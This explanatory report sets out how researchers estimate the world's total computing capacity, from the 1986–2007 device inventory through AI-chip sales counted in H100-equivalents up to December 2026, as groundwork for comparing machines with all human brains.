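# The computing and storage capacity of the world's machines and of all human brains, and when AI hardware would pass the human total

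## What is being counted, and in which units?

The computing capacity of the world's machines is the number of elementary steps, such as additions and multiplications, that all existing computers together could perform in one second. Researchers often compare it with the human total, which is the number of steps per second a computer would need to match one human brain (the brain estimate) multiplied by the roughly eight billion people alive. Machine capacity has grown exponentially for decades, while the number of people changes slowly, so the two figures imply a date when the machines would match the human total (the crossing date). Memory can be compared in the same way, by counting bits stored instead of steps performed.

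Nobody has a direct count of the computing or storage capacity of machines or brains, because no one meters the world's computers, chipmakers seldom publish exact sales, and neuroscientists have no agreed way of counting a brain's operations. The estimates are therefore meant to be accurate only to about the nearest power of ten.

### Powers of ten

The exponent in a power of ten is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10^6 is a million and 10^9 is a billion. Computing uses a prefix for every third power: mega (10^6), giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21). Exponents add when powers of ten are multiplied, so a million chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second perform 10^6 × 10^15 = 10^21 operations per second in total. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

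An estimate of the crossing date can be useful even if either total is wrong by a factor of ten, because machine capacity grows exponentially. If it multiplies by ten every five years, a tenfold error in either total moves the date by five years, and a thousandfold error moves it by fifteen.

Rough figures can also show that other rough figures are wrong. In 2014 Vipul Naik extrapolated from older measurements and put the world's computing capacity at 10^22 to 10^24 operations per second. *Global computing capacity*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, rejected that range because so much hardware would have cost more than a tenth of gross world product. Its own range for the end of 2015 was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21. The group now marks the page as out of date, but its objection to Naik's range only required prices of the right order of magnitude.

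### Operations and instructions

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Floating-point numbers are stored in a form like scientific notation, with a few digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is a speed, but writers often confuse them. The petaflop/s-day, a common unit of work, adds to the confusion because its name contains a speed. It is the work done in a day at 10^15 operations per second, which is 10^15 × 86,400, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. *Transformative AI and Compute* adds that people now use "FLOP" for operations on any kind of number, including whole numbers.

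Older statistics use instructions per second (IPS), usually in millions (MIPS). An instruction is one command in a program, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, comparing them, or jumping to another line. VentureBeat's *MIPS to exaflops in just 40 years* lists a DEC KL 1090, a mainframe that many users shared over terminals and phone lines, at 1.8 MIPS. According to Surf Wiki, many such ratings were peak rates on artificial sequences of instructions, and real programs ran well below them, so testers moved to standard test programs such as Dhrystone.

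The amount of arithmetic per instruction varies. Many instructions do none, while a single instruction on a modern processor can trigger dozens of multiplications. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer at the top of the TOP500 ranking of the fastest machines, has 13.79 million processor cores running at 1.55 billion ticks per second and a theoretical peak of 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That works out to 128 floating-point operations per core per tick. A core typically completes only a handful of instructions per tick, so the machine's FLOP/s are more than ten times its IPS, whereas an old mainframe's IPS exceeded its FLOP/s.

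This matters because the best-known historical series is in MIPS. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, Hilbert and López (2012) say they chose MIPS because data in that unit were plentiful for the 1980s and 1990s, not because they thought it superior. They converted the FLOP/s ratings of supercomputers and graphics chips into MIPS. Anyone who joins their series to present-day chip data has to convert back to FLOP/s, and can easily introduce a tenfold error in either direction.

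Neither unit measures improvements in software, either. Hilbert and López point out that better algorithms let 1 MIPS in 2007 do jobs that 1 MIPS in 1986 could not, and that making an algorithm twice as fast gives the same gain as about a year and a half of hardware progress.

### Precision and the H100-equivalent

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Using more bits makes the number more exact but takes more work. One version of the 8-bit format that NVIDIA (2022) described at the launch of its H100 chip uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. Between 2 and 4 it can represent only eight values, a quarter apart, so pi becomes 3.25.

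That would be useless for designing a bridge. Neural networks put up with it, and as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* recounts, the common formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.) Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. The H100 therefore has no single speed, as the peak figures in NVIDIA's specification show once they are all on the same footing:

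| Numbers stored in | Circuits | Peak operations per second, one H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | ordinary | 3.4 × 10^13 |
| 64 bits | matrix | 6.7 × 10^13 |
| 32 bits | ordinary | 6.7 × 10^13 |
| 16 bits | matrix | 9.9 × 10^14 |
| 8 bits | matrix | 1.98 × 10^15 |

The fastest entry is 58 times the slowest, though both are for the same chip. Precision explains only part of that difference. The big jump, between 32 and 16 bits, comes mostly from the matrix circuits, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. These circuits do little except multiply whole grids of numbers at once, which is most of what a neural network needs.

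NVIDIA's specification for the H100 lists 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers and 1,979 for 16-bit ones, twice the speeds in the table. The listed speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip numbers when enough of them are zero in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, the speeds are half as high, according to a footnote in a copy of NVIDIA's datasheet, and are called "dense" speeds. Because 1,979 teraFLOPS is both the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity and its 8-bit speed without it, a careless reader can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

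The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a common unit for counting AI chips across dozens of designs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about one and a half of them as one H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead, as its *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains.

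One H100e equals about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so a million H100e equal about 2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, or about 10^21 at 16 bits. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the large laboratories now train and run their models with 8-bit numbers. The choice is arbitrary for a comparison with brains, since no one knows how many bits a "brain operation" should have, but the factor of two between 8 and 16 bits is small next to the other uncertainties.

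### Peak speed and achieved speed

Every speed in the table is a ceiling. Real work falls short of it, and in AI training engineers measure the shortfall as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

MFU = (tokens processed per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP/s

A token is a short piece of text, and training on one takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. The forward pass through the network takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass that corrects the network takes four. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, adds more operations as the text gets longer. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each token takes 6 × 10^10 operations, so an H100 working in 16-bit numbers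 could process at most about 16,500 tokens per second. If it processes 6,600, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of that maximum it reaches, is 40%.

Forty percent is the guide's own target for training. The guide lists 57% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight of NVIDIA's older A100 chips and 52% for a 13-billion-parameter model on sixteen. The share tends to fall as models grow because developers have to spread them over more chips. The guide treats anything below 30% as a problem to investigate.

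Much of the loss comes from moving data. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes from its memory and perform 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, or about 590 operations for every byte. Any task that does less arithmetic than that on each byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle part of the time. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that when memory is the bottleneck, a chip's reported utilization, the usual measure, can stay high while its MFU drops. Halving the precision also less than doubles the speed. *Delta-Matching* (2026) cites a measured gain of about 1.7 times for matrix multiplication when an H100-generation chip goes from 16 to 8 bits, and the gain for a whole training run is smaller because some steps stay in 16 bits.

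LineShine's measured speed depends heavily on the test. TOP500 recorded 2.198 exaflop/s, or 80% of the theoretical peak, on a test that solves a huge system of linear equations, a task that suits such machines well. On HPCG, a test built to resemble data-heavy scientific work, LineShine ranked first in the world with 0.022 exaflop/s, less than 1% of its peak.

World totals nearly always add up machines' peak speeds, while brain estimates are meant to describe the computing needed to match a brain at work. Comparing the two overstates the machines' relative capacity, by a factor of perhaps two or three for AI training and by a hundred or more for work like the HPCG benchmark. Useful output can also grow at a different rate from peak speed. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power.

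### Installed capacity, sales and use

Installed capacity is what all existing machines could do if every one ran at full speed. It is a stock, which sales add to over a quarter or a year. Use is how much of that capacity people actually use.

Epoch AI approximates the stock of chips by adding up deliveries. The total slightly overstates the working stock, because a delivered chip may not be online yet and Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have broken or been retired. The total also leaves out chips from smaller designers. Chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of what it owns.

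Growth rates for sales and for stock are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's finding that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 refers to annual sales. If sales are 100 units in the first year, 250 in the second and 625 in the third, the stock goes from 100 to 350 to 975. It grows by a factor of 3.5, then 2.8, and only gradually settles towards 2.5. Once it has settled, the latest year's sales make up 60% of everything ever sold, and the latest two years' sales make up 84%. Failing to subtract retired chips therefore overstates the total only slightly, as long as growth stays fast.

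### Bits, bytes and compression

Storage has a simpler unit, the byte. A byte is eight bits, enough to pick out one of 2^8 = 256 symbols, such as a letter in a common text code. A megabyte is a million bytes. But "bit" has two meanings, as Hilbert and López explain. It can mean a place in the hardware that holds a 0 or a 1, or, in the sense that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. A digit that the receiver could have predicted carries no information in Shannon's sense, though it takes up as much disk space as any other.

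Compression removes the predictable part of data. English text takes eight hardware bits per character in the common code, and a good compression program reduces that to about 1.2. Video shrinks far more, because most of each frame repeats the one before. Hilbert and López give the example of a disk that holds one megabyte of video. With the format common in 2007, it holds one megabyte of information by their measure. The same disk holds 0.45 megabytes with the format of 2000, 0.33 with that of 1993, and a sixtieth of a megabyte with the uncompressed video of 1986.

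They therefore count in optimally compressed bits, meaning the size the stored material would have if all of it were compressed with the best methods available in 2007, with no loss that a person could notice. This puts text, sound, pictures and film on one scale, whether they are stored on paper, tape or disk. The measure does not remove duplicates, so a million copies of one film count a million times.

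### Growth rates

Let g be the factor by which capacity multiplies in a year. After t years it has multiplied by g^t. Setting g^t equal to 2 or to 10 and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the two conversions that the crossing date needs. For the 2.5-fold annual growth in AI chip sales they run:

- Doubling time = ln 2 / ln g = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months.
- Tenfold time = ln 10 / ln g = 2.303 / 0.916 = 2.5 years.

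Capacity that multiplies by ten in five years has g = 10^(1/5) = 1.585, a growth of about 58% a year. Its doubling time is 0.693 / 0.461 = 1.5 years, or 18 months. This tenfold-in-five-years rule agrees with Hilbert and López, who also put the doubling time of computing hardware at about 18 months.

If the human total is R times the installed capacity, the same logarithms give a wait of ln R / ln g years for the machines to match it. If a chip fleet achieves only 40% of its peak, R is 2.5 times as large as it would be at peak. This adds ln 2.5 / ln g years to the wait, which is two years if capacity grows tenfold every five years, or one year if it grows 2.5-fold each year.

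## How much computing did the world have before the AI boom?

The world's computers could together carry out about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second in 2007, the last year for which researchers have counted them type by type. In early 2023, as the AI boom was taking off, the world's graphics chips alone had a combined peak of roughly 4 × 10^21 floating-point operations per second. Estimates for the years in between differ by a factor of up to 5,000, so it is hard to tell how fast computing capacity was growing before AI companies began buying hardware in bulk.

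### The inventory of 1986 to 2007

The count comes from Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López tracked 60 technologies, from vinyl records to supercomputers, between 1986 and 2007. Many of the 60 only store or transmit information. For those that compute, the method was easy to state and laborious to carry out:

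capacity = sum, over all types of device, of (number of devices × instructions per second of one device)

López and Hilbert relied on test results collected by Roy Longbottom and John McCallum for the speed of personal and professional computers, and on the TOP500 ranking for supercomputers. About 300 of their more than 1,100 sources deal with computing. Their 302-page appendix, *Methodological and Statistical Background* (2012), gives the details.

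To add up the devices' computing capacity, Hilbert and López expressed it all in MIPS, as measured by version 1.1 of the Dhrystone test program. The total is installed capacity.

In their 2012 article, Hilbert and López separate general-purpose from application-specific computing. General-purpose computers are those whose users decide what to run: PCs, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators. In 2007 they could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. Their capacity had grown 58% a year since 1986, almost exactly matching the rule of tenfold growth every five years. PCs made up 66% of this capacity, game consoles 25%, phones and handhelds 6%, and servers and mainframes 3%.

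People used little of the world's installed computing capacity. Hilbert and López estimated that they used 6–9% of it, by multiplying the capacity of each kind of machine by the hours its users reported spending on it. This overstates actual use, because they counted a PC as fully in use even while its owner was reading an email.

Application-specific computers do one kind of job, usually inside some other machine. Hilbert and López included three kinds of chip:

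- digital signal processors, which convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems and CD players
- microcontrollers, which run everything from microwave ovens to parts of cars
- graphics processing units (GPUs), which work out what a screen should show

Adding these chips to the general-purpose machines gives a much larger total, and one that grew faster in each period than in the one before:

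| Year | Instructions per second, all computers counted | Multiple of the previous figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | | |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 31 | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 80 | 87% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 109 | 95% |

General-purpose computers held 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 and 3% in 2007. Microcontrollers provided most of the capacity until the mid-1990s, and GPUs provided most of it after that. Hilbert and López counted only three kinds of application-specific chip, which was enough for their aim of showing that application-specific computing was larger than general-purpose computing and that the gap was growing. Their sample leaves out many simpler chips, so it undercounts application-specific computing.

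Hilbert and López published two sets of growth rates from this inventory, both for the same 21 years. In the 2011 paper, general-purpose computing grew 58% a year and application-specific computing grew 83%. In the 2012 article, the rates are 61% and 86%. The rates probably differ because the data were revised, since Hilbert and López mention in the 2012 article that they had updated their appendix, which slightly changed some of the published numbers.

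The newer rates fit the newer series. General-purpose machines had 41% of 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986, or 3.0 × 10^14. Growth of 61% a year would bring that to 6.6 × 10^18 by 2007, close to the published figure, while 58% would give only 4.4 × 10^18. The difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of about 1.5 over 21 years, which hardly matters for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

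### Naik's extrapolation

Nobody repeated the computing inventory for later years, but its trend could be extended. Naik tried this in early 2014, in research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. His "guesstimate" was that the world's computers were performing 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s and could perform 10^22 to 10^24 if they all ran at full capacity, though he added that the energy bill would be prohibitive.

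The trend alone only reaches the bottom of the capacity range. Application-specific computing had been doubling every 14 months. At that rate, it would double six times in the seven years from 2007 to 2014, growing by a factor of 64 from 1.96 × 10^20 to about 1.3 × 10^22.

The rest of the range may come from a misunderstanding. Naik describes the 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second of 2007 as computation that machines actually did, but López and Hilbert state in their appendix that they measured maximum installed capacity. Mistaking the figure for actual use would lead him to scale it up to get capacity, and his range for capacity is 100 times his range for use. He also quotes an estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that home computers use only 0.1–1% of their capacity.

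### Could the world have paid for it?

AI Impacts tested Naik's range against the size of the world economy. The cheapest computing the group knew of in 2015 was on GPUs, at about $3 for each gigaFLOP/s (10^9 FLOP/s). If hardware lasts three years, keeping one gigaFLOP/s in service costs $1 a year. The rest is multiplication:

- 10^22 FLOP/s is 10^13 gigaFLOP/s, which would cost $10^13 a year. Gross world product was about $8 × 10^13, so hardware would take up 13% of it.
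- 10^24 FLOP/s would cost $10^15 a year, or about 1,300% of gross world product.

Katja Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, ran the same test using wealth instead of income. She tripled Naik's range to allow for two more years of growth. At $3 per gigaFLOP/s, that much hardware would have been worth between $10^14 and $10^16, or 40% to 4,000% of the world's total wealth. She also considered whether most computing might belong to a few giant projects that paid far less for it. But her price data already included supercomputers, and Titan, an American supercomputer built from GPUs and ordinary processors, did not seem to be cheaper per operation than its parts.

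This rules out the top of Naik's range at any sensible price, but the bottom, 10^22 FLOP/s, is harder to rule out. If the true price had been 30 cents instead of $3, that capacity would have cost 1.3% of gross world product, a share that AI Impacts itself finds believable.

### An estimate from spending

Hilbert and López had described an alternative to counting devices, which is to take the money spent on hardware and multiply it by performance per dollar. AI Impacts used this method for its own estimate, for the end of 2015:

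1. The world spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on computing hardware in 2015. The range is wide because the market data disagree. One set of figures from the data company Statista has $418 billion for 2012, and another has $987 billion for 2013.
2. At $3 per gigaFLOP/s, that money buys 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
3. If hardware lasts three years and each year's purchases are alike, the stock is three times as large, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
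4. Earlier purchases were probably smaller, and much hardware is not the cheapest available. Longer lifetimes and falling prices push the other way. AI Impacts guessed that the net effect was to lower the estimate by less than a factor of four, and widened the range to 7.5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^21.
5. The bottom of that range lay below the 2007 inventory. The world was unlikely to have lost computing capacity since then, so AI Impacts raised the bottom to 2 × 10^20.

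The final range of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s corresponds to hardware spending of 0.3% to 1.9% of gross world product. AI Impacts last updated the page in April 2020. It now marks the page as out of date and warns that its contents may have been wrong even for 2015.

### Did growth really collapse after 2007?

If both the inventory and the spending estimate are right, the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of 1 to 7.5 in about nine years, or 0–25% a year. Over the previous two decades, the capacity of the two groups of computers had grown by 61% and 86% a year. AI Impacts found the slowdown surprising. It suggested that prices might have been falling more slowly or that people might have cut their spending, but it did not settle the question.

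The 0% growth at the low end of AI Impacts' range can be ignored, because it results from using the 2007 total as the minimum for 2015.

The 25% depends heavily on prices. To check that the world could have afforded the 2007 inventory, AI Impacts valued it at half a cent per MIPS, or $5 per billion instructions per second. The total comes to $1 trillion, or 1.5% of that year's gross world product. The price for 2015 was $3 per billion floating-point operations per second. AI Impacts treats the two units as roughly equal, so its figures imply that computing became only 40% cheaper in eight years. When the price falls this slowly, capacity can't grow much faster than spending, so the price assumptions already build in slow growth.

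If the price had instead halved every two years, it would have been about 31 cents in 2015, and the same money would have bought ten times as much hardware. The estimate before AI Impacts' last two adjustments would then be 3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That implies growth of 40–72% a year since 2007, which would mostly resolve the puzzle.

But a later estimate makes this hard to believe. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) also starts from spending, but uses better data. (TPUs are Google's own AI chips.) It multiplies consulting firms' estimates of annual GPU sales in dollars by the 32-bit operations per second that a dollar bought that year, using price trends from a large data set of GPUs. It then subtracts the chips that had probably failed, assuming that a GPU lasts six years on average, give or take a year and a half. The total across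 all years is 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The low estimate, 1.40 × 10^21 FLOP/s, assumes that GPUs last three years on average, which matches the experience of data centers. The high estimate, 7.71 × 10^21, assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. TPUs add less than 1%, according to a rough calculation based on the only Google data center whose capacity the company had published. TPUs were rated in a 16-bit format, which AI Impacts thought close enough to 32-bit for this purpose. The total is 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, though the figures probably describe peak performance, according to a note from December 2024.

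If the world had owned 3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 2015, its stock would have barely grown or even shrunk by 2023, unless most of it was in something other than GPUs. So a wrong price can't be the whole explanation. The spending method probably contains a second error in the opposite direction, and the two may largely cancel. It assumes that nearly all hardware money buys computing at the price of the cheapest GPU, but much of that money goes to slower processors and to parts that compute nothing, such as screens and cases.

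Growth is also slow when measured between estimates that used different methods. Capacity rose about twentyfold in roughly fifteen years between the 2007 inventory and the 2023 count, or only 22% a year. Using the high estimate for 2023 raises this to 28%.

The 2007 starting total may be too high. It is mostly GPUs, whose speeds Hilbert and López converted from FLOP/s into MIPS, and AI Impacts then treated the result as FLOP/s. If this inflated the total tenfold, the world had about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 2007, and growth up to 2023 averaged about 42% a year. No one has shown that it did, but the correction would bring long-run growth close to the rate in the Chinese series, the only one that used much the same method every year.

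### Yearly totals from China

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Chinese industry ministry, has published a world total for each year from 2020 to 2023. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) introduced the method. CAICT multiplies the number of servers shipped worldwide in each of the last six years by the average speed of a server sold that year, then adds up the results. It uses six years because that is the normal service life of a server. It does the same for AI hardware, and takes its supercomputer figures mainly from the TOP500 list.

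Three later editions continue the series: CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书(2023 年)* (2023) and CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025). All figures are in exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s) and expressed as 32-bit operations:

| Year | General servers | AI hardware | Supercomputers | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 313 | 107 | 9 | 429 |
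| 2021 | 369 | 232 | 14 | 615 |
| 2022 | 440 | 451 | 16 | 906 |
| 2023 | 497 | 875 | 25 | 1,397 |

The total grew by 39% in 2020, 44% in 2021, 47% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. Nearly all of the acceleration came from AI hardware, which roughly doubled each year, while general servers grew by 13% to 19%. Part of the jump in AI hardware between 2020 and 2021 may come from a change of method, because CAICT counted AI chips in its first edition and AI servers in later editions.

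CAICT estimates that growth averaged 39% a year from 2016 to 2023, or tenfold in seven years. The tenfold-in-five-years rule therefore overstated the growth of data-center hardware before the boom, though the actual growth rate had nearly reached the rule's rate by 2023.

CAICT leaves out PCs, phones and all other consumer devices. By its own rule of thumb, two million ordinary notebook computers provide one exaFLOP/s, so a billion would add 500 exaFLOP/s, more than everything CAICT counted for 2020. AI Impacts found several times as much computing capacity in GPUs alone, partly because its sales figures appear to include the graphics chips inside consumer devices.

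A forecast by the Chinese technology company Huawei implies that in 2020 the world had 330 exaFLOP/s of general computing, measured in 32-bit numbers, and 216 exaFLOP/s of AI computing, measured in 16-bit numbers. Huawei expects general computing to reach 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2030, ten times the 2020 level, and AI computing to reach 8.64 × 10^23 FLOP/s, 4,000 times the 2020 level.

The general figure is close to CAICT's 313, though both may draw on the same shipment data. The AI figure is almost exactly twice CAICT's 107. CAICT seems to halve 16-bit speeds to convert them to 32-bit ones. For example, Huawei's earlier forecast, *Computing 2030*, has AI computing passing 100 × 10^21 FLOP/s by 2030, which CAICT reports as 52.5 × 10^21 after conversion.

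Real chips don't behave that way. An H100 is about fifteen times slower on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than on 16-bit matrix arithmetic, so CAICT's AI column is best read as half of the world's 16-bit capacity. On that reading, 16-bit capacity in 2023 was twice the listed 875 exaFLOP/s, or 1.75 × 10^21 operations per second. The equivalent at 8 bits is about 3.5 × 10^21.

CAICT's forecast has held up better than Huawei's. In 2021 CAICT expected computing capacity to grow by more than 50% a year, to 3,300 exaFLOP/s within five years. Growth of exactly 50% would have brought it to 1,448 exaFLOP/s by 2023, slightly above the 1,397 later counted. Huawei first expected AI computing to multiply by 500 between 2020 and 2030, then raised this to 4,000.

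### The same machines at higher precision

Totals are much smaller when computing is measured in 64-bit numbers, the usual standard for scientific work. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 newsletter article, put the 500 fastest supercomputers at 5.2 exaFLOP/s and the public cloud at no more than about 25 exaFLOP/s. The cloud figure includes a self-described wild guess of 30 million servers at half a teraFLOP/s (5 × 10^11 FLOP/s) each. CAICT's rule of thumb is eight times higher, at 4 teraFLOP/s per server in 32-bit numbers. The difference in precision explains a factor of two, and the remaining factor of four gives a fair idea of how rough estimates for ordinary servers are.

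The choice of number format matters even more for AI chips. NVIDIA expected to ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023. The Chip Letter calculated that these would add 14 exaFLOP/s in 64-bit numbers, or about 400 exaFLOP/s on the chips' matrix circuits in a shortened version of the 32-bit format. The second figure is close to the 429 exaFLOP/s that CAICT counted for all the world's servers, AI chips and supercomputers in 2020.

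## How much computing does the world have now?

By early December 2026, companies had bought AI chips that could together perform about 9 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second at peak. Phones, PCs, game consoles and ordinary servers add roughly 5 × 10^22. To the nearest power of ten, the world total is 10^23 operations per second. The figure for AI chips is much more reliable than the one for everything else, because a few companies design nearly all of the chips and most of them publish their revenue.

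### Counting chips from revenue

NVIDIA reports its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group gets from one to the other. It starts with the revenue that NVIDIA labels "compute", which leaves out networking equipment, and takes off a few percent for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly from what NVIDIA's executives said on earnings calls, and divides by price:

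chips sold of one model = compute revenue × that model's share / average price

In the twelve months to January 2024, for example, NVIDIA's compute revenue was $38.9 billion. The H100 brought in roughly 80% of that, at an average price of about $30,700, which gives 1.0 million chips. The full model uses a separate share for each quarter, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 1.05 million chips for the same period.

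Price is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. Press reports and analysts have put the price of an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000. Some of these figures are for the chip alone, and others are the price of a whole server divided by the number of chips in it. In one breakdown, an H100 server cost 38% more than its eight chips. Most Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, go into racks of 72. Estimates of the rack price range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, and part of the rack price counts as networking revenue. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for the first version of the rack, and on $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or its successor, the H200, in 2025.

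In late 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, not counting China. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately, so the 6 million GPUs were 3 million chips. His figures gave outsiders a rare chance to check Epoch AI's model, which gave estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million chips, about 8% too high for the older generation and 15% too low for the newer one. Since a Blackwell chip does more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100, the model probably underestimates NVIDIA's total computing power slightly.

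Huang also put revenue from the older generation at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's split of the revenue gives about $126 billion. Some of the difference could come from rounding, sales of complete servers, or sales of a cheaper data-center chip that Epoch AI leaves out.

AMD gets the same treatment as NVIDIA, but the other designers need different evidence.

**Google** designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom chips, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of the custom chip revenue, so it spent about $12 billion. Dividing this by the price per chip gives the number of TPUs it bought. There is no price list, so Epoch AI estimates the price by adding up the cost of a TPU's silicon, memory, packaging and other parts,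 then allowing for Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at 50–65%. With a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7. Other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

**Amazon** announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated 2.5 million. It had counted the chips in two large data centers, helped by satellite images, and guessed what share of Amazon's fleet they held.

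**Huawei** publishes no comparable data, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. For 2025, these range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). This gap barely affects the world total, because Huawei supplied only about 6% of the AI chips sold that year.

Most of the resulting 90% intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 in either direction. The total is probably a bit more accurate than its parts, because errors for the smaller designers partly cancel. Also, Epoch AI attributes more than 66% of the world's AI computing power to NVIDIA, whose sales are the best documented.

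Past corrections also show that a mistake about which chips a company bought can matter more than a mistake about how many. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the group cut its Trainium2 count from 2.5 to 1.4 million chips in March 2026. This was a large change for Amazon, but it lowered the world total by only about 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4%. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36%, although its count of TPUs rose by only 5%. It had concluded that Google's suppliers switch to new models faster than it had assumed.

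Epoch AI's count includes retired chips, but they make little difference to the total. Chips sold up to the end of 2023 came to about 1.6 million H100e, so if owners had scrapped all of them, the total for mid-2026 would be about 5% lower.

### How many have companies bought?

The first estimate of the world total appeared in January 2026, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100e. At full load, the chips alone would have drawn over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City. The January total fits Epoch AI's later estimate of about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave about 20 million for the end of 2025.

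By coincidence, the five largest designers had also shipped about 20 million actual chips by then, so the average AI chip was about as fast as an H100. Weaker chips, such as Google's older TPUs, offset the stronger Blackwells. The chip count and the H100-equivalent count will diverge as newer chips replace older ones, so it matters which one a source reports.

Two of Epoch AI's findings together imply a stock of about 31 million H100e in mid-2026. The stock was about 12 million in mid-2025, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Sales figures give a similar estimate. Companies bought about 5.3 million H100e in the first half of 2025. If they bought 2.5 times as much in the first half of 2026, that adds 13 million to the 20 million of December 2025, for a total of 33 million.

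If the stock of 31 million kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 31 million × 2.6^(5/12), or 46 million, five months later in December. Adding up quarterly sales that grow 2.5-fold a year gives an estimate of 45 million.

| Date | AI chips sold to date, in H100e | 8-bit operations per second | 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 3.2 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
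| End of 2024 | 6.7 million | 1.3 × 10^22 | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| Mid-2025 | 12 million | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 4.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| Mid-2026 | 31 million | 6.2 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Early December 2026 (extrapolated) | 45 million | 9.0 × 10^22 | 4.5 × 10^22 |

The row for 2023 agrees well with the Chinese series, which starts from server shipments instead of chip revenue. The AI column in that series, converted to 8 bits, came to about 3.5 × 10^21 for 2023.

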